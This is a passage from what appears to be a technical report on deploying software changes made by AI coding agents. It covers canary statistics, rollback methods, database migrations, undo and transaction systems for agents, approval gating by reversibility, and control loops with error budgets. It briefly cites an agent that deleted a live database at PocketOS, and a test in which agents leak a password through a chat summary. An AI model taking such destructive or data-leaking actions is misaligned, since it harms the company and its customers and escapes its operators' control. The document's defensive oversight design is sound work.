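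Many companies also keep people involved when they use these tools. Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, write that canary tools such as Kayenta still depend on fixed rules and human approval. They propose handing the decision to AI agents in steps. The agents would at first only recommend actions, and could later roll back small canaries on their own.

### Checking continuously

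The figure of 24,000 requests applies only if the pipeline waits for all of them and then tests once. That takes 40 minutes, which is too long to wait when a checkout is clearly failing, so pipelines check every few minutes or seconds. Each check is another chance for random variation to cross the limit. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

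Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solve this because they are designed for continuous checking. A simple one for the postcode bug keeps a running score, starting at 1. After each request, the program multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at 0.1%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the score, while a success lowers it by about 0.1%. The pipeline rolls back the change if the score reaches 20.

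If the release is healthy, the score's average value stays at 1 however many requests arrive. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, so the pipeline can check the score after every request without pushing the risk of a false alarm above that limit. If the failure rate really is 0.2%, the score reaches 20 after about 8,400 requests on average, or 14 minutes. If every request fails, it reaches 20 within five requests.

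Part of the saving in data comes from treating the old version's failure rate as known. A test that measures both versions side by side needs more data. The team must also decide in advance how large a fault the test should detect. At a true failure rate of 0.13%, the score in this example tends to fall, so the test would probably pass a release that fails 30% more often than the old one. A release still needs bake time under the sequential test, because the pipeline must have a rule for when to stop waiting and call the release healthy.

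### Blaming one rollout among many

When several changes go out at once, a program may detect a fault correctly and still stop the wrong release. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had this problem on a large scale. It ran more than 300 rollouts a day, over a fifth of them lasted more than 1,000 minutes, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the system that Microsoft built to decide which rollout to blame. It works in five steps:

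1. Gandalf sorts error messages into types of fault and uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
2. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component that the machine received before the fault, and as a veto in favour of every component it received afterwards. Votes soon after a deployment weigh the most.
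3. For each suspect, Gandalf calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received that component during the period. It drops suspects below 80%.
4. It blames the remaining component with the highest score, and gradually reduces the scores of older rollouts.
5. A classifier that learned from past cases decides whether the fault affects enough machines, clusters and customers to stop the rollout.

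The score in the second step is

S = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

where Pᵢ is the number of votes in time window i, B is the number of vetoes, and the weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1 for windows of one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the deployment. With 30 votes and no vetoes, the fraction in the brackets is 31. With 30 votes and 28 vetoes it is 3/29, and its logarithm is negative, because a fault that was almost as common before the rollout as after it probably has another cause.

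The third step separates rollouts that happened at about the same time. Suppose 40 machines crash, of which 36 (90%) had just received a new network agent and 20 (50%) had just received a new disk driver. The driver's share is lower, so it is no longer treated as a possible cause. In Microsoft's tests, this step raised precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by 77%. The step cannot separate the agent from the driver if both always reach the same machines at the same time, however much data of this kind is collected.

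Gandalf runs a quick analysis that covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower analysis looks back over 30 days and takes about three hours. It correctly traced crashes to a network update deployed 24 hours before they began, while many other updates were under way on the same clusters.

Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' systems, with 92.4% precision. They also report 100% recall (the share of real faults caught), but they count only high-impact outages as misses, so missing a smaller fault would not lower the figure. Of the rollouts that Gandalf stopped, it stopped 99.2% before they reached production and the rest early in production.

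The recall reported for the services that manage those machines is harder to accept. Over more than 1,200 deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its precision was therefore 37 out of 39, or 94.9%, as reported. Its recall, by the usual definition, was also 37 out of 39, but the paper reports 99.8%. That figure is close to the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which would be high for almost any system when few deployments are faulty. A recall of 95% is still good, but with only 39 real faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 83% and 99%.

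One of the two misses happened because the logs were incomplete. The other happened because the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error, so Gandalf could not identify the fault. Both problems are relevant to code nobody has read. Gandalf also depends on people who know the software to specify which errors matter. Azure's developers, who understood their components, had set their own weights for 47% of fault types, and recall fell by 73.2% when Microsoft removed the weights for new faults in a test. Li and colleagues also assume that every change has had rigorous review and extensive testing before it reaches Gandalf, and Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* likewise places Gandalf after pre-release tests and local monitoring.

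Human judgement did not always improve on Gandalf's decisions. When Gandalf stopped one update because of failures in a different component, the team behind the update said from experience that it was unrelated to the failures, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated properly and found that its update had caused the failures.

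### When changes arrive faster than canaries finish

Intercom's *The safety of speed* describes 180 releases a day, most of them without human intervention. That is one every eight minutes, so if each needed a 40-minute canary, five would be running at any time. A company that releases this often can test changes in batches or let the canaries overlap.

Batching works well at moderate volumes. The table uses the same two volumes as before and the same assumed rate of one bad change in a thousand.

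| | 2,500 changes a day | 30,000 changes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that arrive during a 40-minute canary | 69 | 833 |
| Chance that a batch of that size contains a bad change | 7% | 57% |
| Further canaries needed to find one bad change by halving | 7 | 10 |

At the higher volume, most batches fail, and each failure delays hundreds of good changes. If the fault appears only under real traffic, each halving of the batch to find it needs another canary, so ten halvings take nearly seven hours. A fifth of the batches contain two or more bad changes, which makes halving unreliable.

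Batches can also form by accident. Amazon's ban on night and weekend deployments makes changes accumulate, and AWS tries to keep these periods short so that few changes are waiting when deployments resume. Emergency freezes on deployment have the same effect. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the announcement of a talk by two Netflix employees, warns that when a company lifts a freeze, all the delayed changes reach production together. Stopping releases during an incident may be wise, but it makes the first release afterwards riskier.

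Overlapping canaries avoid the wait. Amazon sends a new set of changes into the first stage as soon as the previous set moves on, so different regions run different versions. However, the pipeline may be unable to identify which change caused a problem. If an alarm fires for any of a team's services, Amazon rolls back all of that team's ongoing deployments in the region. This is safe and quick, but it also removes good changes, and the team must then work out which change was bad.

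A company can keep the changes apart by putting each behind its own feature flag and assigning customers to each flag at random. Customers who have change A are then no more likely than others to have change B, so the program can estimate the effect of each. But every canary still uses traffic. Suppose the shop with 500 requests a second allows at most 10% of them to go to unproven versions. That is 4.32 million requests a day, enough for 180 canaries of 24,000 requests each. Agents can increase the number of changes without increasing the number of customers. To keep detecting faults as small as the postcode bug, the shop would have to put 14 changes in each canary at 2,500 changes a day, and 167 at 30,000.

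### Faults that pass a canary

Even with plenty of traffic and one change at a time, a canary will miss the latent faults, undercharged deliveries and security holes described earlier. Commands that an agent runs directly on live data never go through a canary at all. Several other kinds of fault can also get past one:

- A slow fault, such as a memory leak, can take longer to appear than the bake time allows, and Li and colleagues show one that took more than 32 hours to detect.
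- A fault that affects one customer in 100,000 causes too few failures to stand out from the usual ones.
- A fault of scale appears only when every server runs the new version, because an extra database query from 2% of servers is a small load and the same query from all of them may be too much.
- Damage to a shared database can hurt the old and new versions equally, so comparing them shows no difference.
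- A change that breaks its own telemetry looks healthy because the system no longer records its errors.
- A decline in quality that no metric captures may first surface in complaints three weeks later, as paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out.

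## Engineering practice: undoing a change and its effects

When a canary fails, or a fault gets past it, the team has to choose how to undo the change. Most methods only change which code is running. They don't repair data the faulty code has already written or recall anything it has sent to customers.

### Six ways to undo a change

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves changed | Typical time | What the team must prepare |
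| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off a feature flag | The old behaviour of one feature | Data, sent messages, and the faulty code, which stays installed but idle | Seconds | A flag in the code and an old path that still works |
| Shift traffic | The old version, for every user | Data and sent messages | Seconds to minutes | A second set of servers running the old version |
| Redeploy the previous version | The old code and libraries on every server | Data, sent messages, and the faulty edits in the codebase | Minutes to an hour | A stored build that can read today's data |
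| Revert the commit (the saved set of edits) | The old text of the codebase | Production, until the next deployment, and all data | Minutes to days, depending on the pipeline | Small changes that later work doesn't build on |
| Restore data from a snapshot | The data as it stood at one moment | The code and all outside systems; it also erases everything written since | Seconds to hours | Recent snapshots that somebody has tried restoring |
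| Run a compensating action, such as a refund | An acceptable outcome for the person affected | A record of both the mistake and the correction | Seconds to days | Code for the correction and a list of who needs it |

Suppose a new version of the online shop's checkout charges one customer in 20 twice, and 2,000 people pay before an alarm fires. Turning off the flag stops the double charges but does not refund the 100 customers already overcharged. Restoring the order database to its state before the release would make things worse, because it would delete all 2,000 orders without reversing the payments. The shop has to turn off the flag and refund the 100 customers. To issue the refunds, it needs a record of which orders the faulty version handled.

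The fastest methods need the most preparation. As paddo points out, adding an off switch during an outage requires the kind of deployment the team hoped to avoid. Shifting traffic requires a blue/green deployment, in which the old version keeps running on its own servers beside the new one so that traffic can return to it. The company pays for both sets of servers while both run. Redeployment is cheaper but slower. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends replacing at most 33% of the servers at a time, so that the others can carry the load. It suggests the same limit for a fast rollback. If each group takes five minutes, the rollback takes at least 15 minutes.

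Redeployment can still become routine. According to paddo, Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 (18%) of those releases, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe has not published how many of those rollbacks were triggered by false alarms.

### When old code meets new data

A rollback can fail if the new version has changed data that the old version depends on. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri writes that the most common obstacle to rollback at Amazon is a change of protocol, meaning the way programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them. This can cause errors even before a rollback, because during a gradual release some servers still run the old version and may try to open the new files.

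A protocol change that looks trivial can cause servers to drop their connections. In one of Pokkunuri's examples, servers signal to each other every five seconds that they are running, and an edit changes the interval to ten. Servers on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the updated servers as dead and close the connections. Pokkunuri considers such problems hard to find by reading code, so Amazon tests for them. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers in a realistic test environment, then on all of them, and then roll back in the same stages while simulated traffic continues. A test is probably better suited to finding these problems than a human reviewer.

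The test environment has to resemble production. A change once passed Amazon's tests but caused errors in production because each service in the test environment had a single server, so two versions never ran side by side. The team behind Amazon's DynamoDB database also rolls back on purpose before every deployment. The team warns, in a paper quoted by Willison (2022), that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release.

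When a change would make rollback unsafe, AWS splits it into two deployments. Suppose a service stores its files in XML format and needs to switch to JSON. In the first deployment, called Prepare, every server gains the ability to read JSON but continues to write XML. In the second, called Activate, the servers begin writing JSON. If Activate goes wrong, the team can go back to the Prepare version, which reads both formats.

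However, the team can't roll back past Prepare once any JSON has been written. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two deployments, to be reasonably sure nobody will need the older version. Engineers also confirm that every server has received Prepare, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. The wait would be just as long even if an AI agent wrote both changes in minutes.

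### Changing a database without losing the way back

Database changes need the same caution. Suppose the shop's order table stores each delivery charge as text, such as "$4.99", in a column named charge. An agent is changing this to a whole number of cents, 499, in a column named charge_cents, so that programs can add charges up. Converting the column in place would break every server still running the old code. The expand-and-contract method avoids this by adding the new column first and removing the old one last.

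| Step | Change | If the shop then returns to earlier code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Add | Create an empty charge_cents column | The old code ignores it |
| 2. Write both | Save each new order's charge in both columns | New orders have no value in charge_cents until the shop fills it in again |
| 3. Copy | Convert the charges of existing orders | The old column is untouched |
| 4. Move reads | Read from charge_cents, but keep writing both | The old column is still complete |
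| 5. Stop writing the old column | Save new charges only in charge_cents | Code from before step 4 finds gaps, which the shop can fill from charge_cents |
| 6. Drop | Delete the charge column | **Rollback now loses data:** code that uses the column fails, and any information held only there is gone |

The last column of the table matters most when the conversion was wrong. Suppose the shop once sold to Canada and stored those charges as "C$4.99". The agent's conversion turns both "$4.99" and "C$4.99" into 499. Nothing crashes, so a canary is unlikely to detect the mistake. An accountant who finds it during steps 3 to 5 can ask for a new conversion from the old column. After step 6, only a backup shows which orders were Canadian, and the shop may keep backups for only a month.

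A feature flag doesn't help at that point either, because the old code that runs when the flag is off may read the dropped column, as paddo notes. The shop could reasonably let an agent carry out the first five steps without human review, but require a wait of several weeks and a person's approval before the sixth.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Restoring a snapshot removes the damage a fault caused, but also all the good work done since the snapshot was taken. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail store, built as part of the Recovery-Oriented Computing project, that could keep the good work. It adds two components to an ordinary mail server. A storage system underneath the server takes regular snapshots of the disk. A program in front of the server intercepts each request from users and other mail servers, and records what the sender wanted, such as "delete this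 message", before the server handles it.

Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter badly and it discards good mail for three hours. The operator then goes through three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator restores the whole disk, including the operating system, to a moment before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter, or makes any other change, even replacing the mail server.
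3. **Replay.** The system carries out the three hours of recorded requests again on the repaired server.

The wrongly discarded mail now arrives, and messages that users deleted in those three hours disappear again. The log has to record requests because replaying their results would also bring back the damage.

Replay can produce a history that contradicts what people have already seen. For example, a message that somebody read this morning may be missing. The system keeps a compact fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with what the replayed request returns. It ignores differences that nobody could have noticed, since most of these are the intended effect of the repair. If a user did see the earlier version, the system adds a message to the mailbox explaining and apologising for the change. A message whose folder no longer exists goes into a Lost&Found folder. If a user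 deleted a message after reading text that the repair then altered, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user, who may now want to keep the message.

Effects on people outside the system are harder to undo. If a misconfigured server rejects a message, the sender normally gets a failure notice and may telephone instead. Brown and Patterson delay the final notice, typically for four hours, and meanwhile tell the sender that delivery failed but the server will keep trying. An operator who fixes the fault within that time can still get the message delivered. Once the final notice has gone out, replay doesn't deliver the message, because nobody knows what the sender has done since.

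In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the storage system could restore a snapshot in about eight seconds, but this destroyed all later snapshots, so the operator could not reverse the undo. A slower method that kept them took nearly ten minutes. Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, and peak load was 6.7 a second, so replaying an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether real operators recover better with the tool.

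E-mail suits this design unusually well because its users make only a few kinds of request and tolerate delays. In the online shop, an item might be sold out by the time an order is replayed, and the snapshot doesn't include the bank's records.

### Undo for AI agents

About twenty years later, another Berkeley-led group applied the idea to language models. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand, so an agent can act first if the user can undo what it did. GoEX pairs each action with an undo action, such as deleting a Slack message after posting it. A developer can supply the pair, or a language model can propose it. For files and databases, GoEX can then test the proposal in an isolated copy.

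For databases, GoEX also offers a safer method, which holds the agent's changes in an open transaction until the user accepts or cancels them. This guarantees a clean reversal, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail, Patil and colleagues instead limit what the agent can access. An agent asked to post on Slack, for example, gets no access to the user's bank account.

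Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents that run for long periods. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves checkpoints of an agent's files and its working memory, the record of what it has read and done, so that both can be restored together. On 82 engineering tasks, agents completed 62% without rewinding and 88% with it. Restoring the memory without the files lowered the share to 44%, because the changes from the abandoned attempt were still there. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo a network request that has already been sent.

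*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent that problem by treating a whole task as a transaction. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together and then releases all of it or none. Checking each step separately can miss a violation. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel, and each step would look normal. Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that led to such violations. Cordon stopped all 45 before release, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Rolling back took about four milliseconds because nothing had left the system yet. After release, Cordon can only help with compensation. An agent that needs a reply, such as a booking number, also can't continue while its request waits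 in the outbox.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent's actions take effect immediately and logs them. If the task fails, RAC compensates for each action by running its opposite, such as cancelling a flight the agent booked. It starts with the latest action so that it never removes something a remaining action depends on. In one test, the third of three flight bookings always failed, and the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with one model and in none of three with a supposedly stronger one. Three runs per model are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that compensation is unreliable.

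RAC also treats an action with no known opposite as having no side effects. This is the wrong default for safety, because an action such as e-mailing every customer has side effects but no opposite. Even a well-designed compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If several agents are working at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

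Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action. An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice may have no record of the payment and pay again. AgentRewind avoids repeating actions from before a checkpoint by reading their results from its log, but any outside action taken after the checkpoint needs a separate record.

Without tools like these, agents rarely fix their own mistakes. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), the best model fully recovered from 16% of errors unaided, and 15 of the 129 errors were provably impossible to fix.

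### Effects that have no undo

Some effects remain whatever method the team uses:

- **Sent messages.** The shop can send a correction, but it can't make people forget the first message.
- **Leaked secrets.** The shop can replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working. It can't replace its customers' home addresses.
- **Deleted backups.** Once the last copy has gone, there is nothing to restore.
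- **Installed mobile releases.** Customers keep the faulty app on their phones until they install a newer one. paddo calls this the original reason for feature flags, which let a company switch off a risky feature in an app it can't recall.
- **Cached content.** Correcting a web page doesn't correct copies that other servers have already stored.

One answer is to delay the effect. If the shop holds its order e-mails for ten minutes, it can delete the faulty ones before they go out. But the delay has to be longer than detection takes. Detecting the postcode bug took a canary of about 40 minutes, so a ten-minute outbox would have sent most of the faulty e-mails by then.

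The shop can delete a record in stages, first hiding it and then erasing it 30 days later if nobody has objected. Hidden records still take up storage, and a customer who asks the shop to erase personal data may have to wait.

Backups should be in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agents nor the production servers hold. An agent that deletes the live database, as happened at PocketOS, then can't use the same credentials to delete the backups. The storage system can also enforce a minimum retention period that no ordinary administrator can shorten.

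In the loss formula, these measures lower q, the share of failures whose damage nobody can undo. Compensation usually lowers D, the size of the permanent loss, because a refund returns the customer's money but not their time or trust.

### Reversibility as a basis for permissions

Some actions will remain irreversible, and a company can require approval only for those. *MemTX* (2026) does this for agents by gating irreversible tools and leaving reversible ones open. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an action can be reversed, and gives zero to any action with side effects outside the system. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of actions, each with a default permission. The examples below apply these classes to the shop.

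| Class | How the agent could recover | Default permission | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | There is no change to undo | Act | Reading an order |
| R1 | By restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | By compensating, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Booking a courier who charges a small cancellation fee |
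| R3 | With another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removing a colleague's access |
| R4 | It could not | Never act alone | Publishing the customer list |

R1 applies only if the agent has a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that later work can also make an undo harmful. In all eight test cases where a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. A merge kept the colleague's edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left the decision to a person when both had edited the same line. In another test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. This returned the database to its state before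 the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed. These are small, hand-picked cases, but the problem should grow with the number of changes. At 30,000 changes a day, an action that was safe to undo may become unsafe to undo within an hour.

The classes are also difficult to assign. Sufi, with help from an AI system, rated 148 tools that already had a draft class and agreed with the draft for only 75 of them. Sufi's rating was stricter for 67 of the other 73.

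The scheme also did little to reduce the number of approvals people had to give. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, mostly office and customer-service tasks. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule requiring approval before every write. In recordings of attacks, their rules caught all 29 harmful actions that could be traced, while the simple rule caught 18. The whole advantage came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. A company that wants fewer approval requests probably has to make more of its actions reversible first, for example with outboxes and staged deletion.

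Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for companies that use its coding agent Claude Code, sets different permissions for releasing and rolling back. In the development environment, the agent may do both freely. In staging, an engineer approves each release, or the approved merge counts as permission. In production, the agent may check the system's health and roll it back, but it can release a new version only after a named release manager approves it. Each environment has its own access token, so an agent working in staging can't reach production. If the program that checks for approval crashes, the system refuses the release.

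The company approves rollback in advance, so no one has to approve it when it is needed. Rollback is a single command, and the lesson recommends rehearsing it regularly in staging. In the lesson's example, an agent releases a version to staging, waits five minutes and rolls back if more than 1% of requests to any part of the service cause server errors.

This asymmetry makes sense in most cases because a release introduces something new, while a rollback returns to a version that people have already approved and customers have used. If the agent rolls back a good release by mistake, the usual result is a delay until the manager approves it again.

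But a rollback can do more damage than the fault. If the shop dropped its old charge column this morning, yesterday's version of the checkout can't run. If today's release closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it. The shop should therefore keep a list of versions that have passed a rollback test against the current data, limit the agent's standing permission to those versions, and remove a version when a later change makes it unsafe.

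## Control theory and tests: keeping the feedback loop tied to the organisation's goals

Staged release and rollback together form a feedback loop. A program measures the running system, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference, and the next measurement shows whether the action worked. Engineers can use control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to work out whether such a loop will settle or swing back and forth. Because the theory can't establish whether the target was worth pursuing, an organisation also has to check that its measurements still reflect its goals.

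### The loop as a controller

*A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2005) defines the standard parts of a control loop for computer systems, and the online shop has a counterpart for each.

| Part | At the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Target system, which the loop manages | The checkout |
| Reference input, the desired value | At most 0.2% of checkouts fail |
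| Measured output | The share of checkouts that fail |
| Transducer, which converts or smooths the measurement | A five-minute average |
| Control error, the gap between desired and measured values | 0.3 percentage points, if 0.5% of checkouts fail |
| Controller | The deployment pipeline |
| Control input, the setting that the controller can change | Which version runs, and for how many customers |
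| Disturbance | A faulty release, or an outage at the bank |
| Noise | Random variation in the failure rate |

If the bank's outage is causing the failures, rolling back the checkout to an older version will not fix them. A pipeline that can only roll back may keep doing so anyway.

Two years earlier, Kephart and Chess (2003) of IBM had described the same loop in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Autonomic systems would manage themselves according to goals that people set, in four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In their example, an accounting system installs a five-module upgrade. Minutes later, tests find wrong output in three of the modules, and the system immediately returns to its old version. It then studies the log files, works out which module caused the fault and sends a report to a software developer. The developer's work was the only step in the loop still done by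 a person, and companies can now give that to coding agents too.

### Delay and over-reaction

Diao and colleagues judge a controller by whether it is stable, how close it gets to the target, how quickly it settles and how far it overshoots. In one of their examples, a badly designed controller was supposed to hold a web server's processor use at 50%, but it reacted too strongly to random variation and made processor use swing up and down more and more widely. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues write in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems* that computing practitioners usually design feedback loops ad hoc, and often get large oscillations or slow adaptation as a result.

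Automatic rollback can over-react in a similar way. Suppose the shop's pipeline checks the average failure rate over the past 30 minutes and rolls back one version whenever it exceeds 1%. At 10:00 a release starts to fail 10% of checkouts, against the usual 0.1%. The average passes 1% just before 10:03, and the pipeline restores the previous version. This fixes the fault, but the three minutes of high failures stay in the average until 10:30. If the pipeline checks every five minutes, it rolls back five more times and undoes five good releases.

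Two programs that undo each other's changes can also cause repeated rollback and redeployment. Suppose a second program keeps production on the newest approved version, so it reinstalls the faulty release after each rollback. If detection takes ten minutes, and rolling back and reinstalling take another five, the release goes out four times an hour. The canary's customers have the fault for 40 minutes of every hour, although both programs work as designed. Kephart and Chess warned that when several programs adapt to one another, nothing guarantees that they will settle, even if outside conditions stay the same.

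A cooldown prevents this by barring a withdrawn version for a set time or, better, until a test shows that the fault is gone. A rate limit might allow two automatic rollbacks an hour, after which the pipeline stops all releases and calls an engineer. Baqar and colleagues cap test retries for their deployment agents, and include rate limits and an off switch for agents that adjust feature flags. They also forbid some automatic actions while alerts are noisy, which seems riskier, since a real outage can set off many alerts at once. Any such limit slows the response to a second genuine fault, so it makes sense to restrict redeployment more tightly than rollback.

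Delay also limits how strongly a program should react. Suppose the shop lets a program set a daily quota for agents' changes, with a target of ten urgent repairs a day. One change in 100 needs an urgent repair, so the right quota is 1,000, but the agents are making 2,000. Each evening the program compares the day's repairs with the target. If faults surface on the day of release, the program can cut the quota to 1,000 that evening. The table shows what happens if faults take two days to surface.

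| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quota, correcting the whole excess each day | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Quota, correcting a quarter of it | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,060 | 940 | 880 | 860 | 880 | 910 |

In the first row, the program has already cut the quota to 1,000 on day 1, but it still counts 20 repairs from older changes, so it cuts again. Later it counts no repairs and raises the quota far too high. The pattern repeats every eight days. The gentler rule overshoots a little and then settles near 1,000. With a delay of two days, a rule of this kind settles only if it corrects less than about 62% of the excess each day.

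### Error budgets as a target

A feedback loop that slows agents down needs a target that a program can measure. Many companies use an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 0.1% failure, so a complete outage uses up the budget in 43.2 minutes, and partial failures use it more slowly.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* measures this speed as a burn rate, the current error rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 14.4, 1.44% of requests fail and the service spends 14.4 hours' worth of budget every hour. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, that is 2% of the budget. Google suggests these starting values for alerts:

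| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget spent over the long window | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Call an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Call an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for working hours |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for working hours |

The alert fires only while the burn rate exceeds the limit in both windows. The long window prevents alerts for brief spikes, and the short one turns the alert off soon after the fault ends. The same pair of windows would have prevented the five needless rollbacks above, because with a short window of two and a half minutes, the alert would have cleared before the pipeline's next check.

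Error budgets work badly for small services. If a service gets ten requests an hour, a single failure gives a burn rate of 10 for that hour at a 99% target and 100 at 99.9%, and the stricter target allows only seven failures a month. Very strict targets are also a problem, because a complete outage uses up the monthly budget for 99.999% in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems could alert anyone. If the faulty release reaches only 1% of users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes, so a canary gives the feedback loop time to respond.

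A company also needs a rule for what happens when the error budget runs out. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), written at Google for an imaginary game service, the team halts all changes except top-priority repairs and security fixes once the service exceeds its four-week error budget. The team must also write up an investigation of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. Thurgood calls the budget "a control mechanism" for moving attention to stability, and applies it to releases because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

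A program could apply a similar policy to agents without waiting for a meeting. The agents might work at full speed while more than half the budget remains, at half speed below that, and only on urgent repairs once it is gone. Reducing the speed in steps causes smaller swings than stopping and restarting work. The program should stop agents from writing new changes as well as releasing them, because a backlog makes the first releases after a freeze risky. Google Cloud (2018) has seen such backlogs lead to a series of broken releases.

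The four-week window also makes the budget a slow controller. A one-hour outage exceeds the four-week budget of about 40 minutes. Under Thurgood's policy, releases could then stop for up to four weeks, until the outage drops out of the window, even if the team fixed the cause the same day. Google Cloud describes a policy that avoids some of this delay by blocking releases only if the budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause.

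### Three loops at different speeds

An error budget covers a whole service, so using it up slows every agent, including those that had nothing to do with the failure. It also counts only the failures that somebody thought to measure. An organisation can deal with both problems by adding slower feedback loops around the pipeline.

| | Minutes | Days | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Is this release harming the system? | Does one agent or type of change fail too often? | Do the metrics still represent what the organisation wants? |
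| Evidence | Errors and response times on the canary | Faults traced to each agent and type of change | Refunds, complaints, accounts and audits |
| Action | Roll back | Require approval for that agent or type, or stop it | Change the metrics, targets or permissions |
| Who acts | A program | A program, under rules that people set | People |

Each loop should run more slowly than the one inside it, so that it evaluates results after the faster loop has finished reacting. If the daily loop restricted an agent during every alarm, it would often restrict the wrong agent.

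The daily loop needs rules for granting autonomy as well as withdrawing it. Meta's system for approving low-risk changes uses a 60-day track record. Baqar and colleagues hand control to agents gradually, through four levels of trust with a threshold for each move up. An agent may act with a person's approval after 30 recommendations with 85% accuracy. It may roll back canaries serving up to 20% of traffic by itself after 50 actions with 90% agreement. Full autonomy, with an off switch and continuous audit, requires 100 deployments with 95% success and no broken rules.

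These thresholds are too loose for an agent that makes thousands of changes. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of deployments has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation. At 2,500 changes a day, it would break a rule 25 times a day. A success rate of 95% allows 50 times as many failures as the rate of one in 1,000 assumed earlier. Baqar and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks, never reached full autonomy, and produced partly simulated results, so it provides little evidence on whether the levels work.

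Small samples also limit what the daily loop can detect. By the formula used for canary traffic, detecting that an agent's failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 24,000 changes in each of the two periods compared, or about ten days per period at 2,500 changes a day. For a type of change that makes up 1% of the total, each period would need to last more than two and a half years. Even a rise to 1% in that type's failure rate would take 44 days to confirm. The daily loop can therefore detect when an agent has become much worse, but a moderate rise in the failure rate of a rare type of change can go unnoticed for a long time.

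In the monthly loop, people question the targets themselves. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends using reliability targets to decide what engineers should work on, for example by estimating whether automatic rollback or a second copy of the database would save more of the error budget. A badly chosen target therefore misdirects both the engineers and the pipeline. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of mistakes in specifying goals, and thought such mistakes would be hard to trace. CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, predicts that reliability engineers will increasingly set rules, tolerances and error budgets for the agents that handle recovery, which would make the monthly loop a large part of their job.

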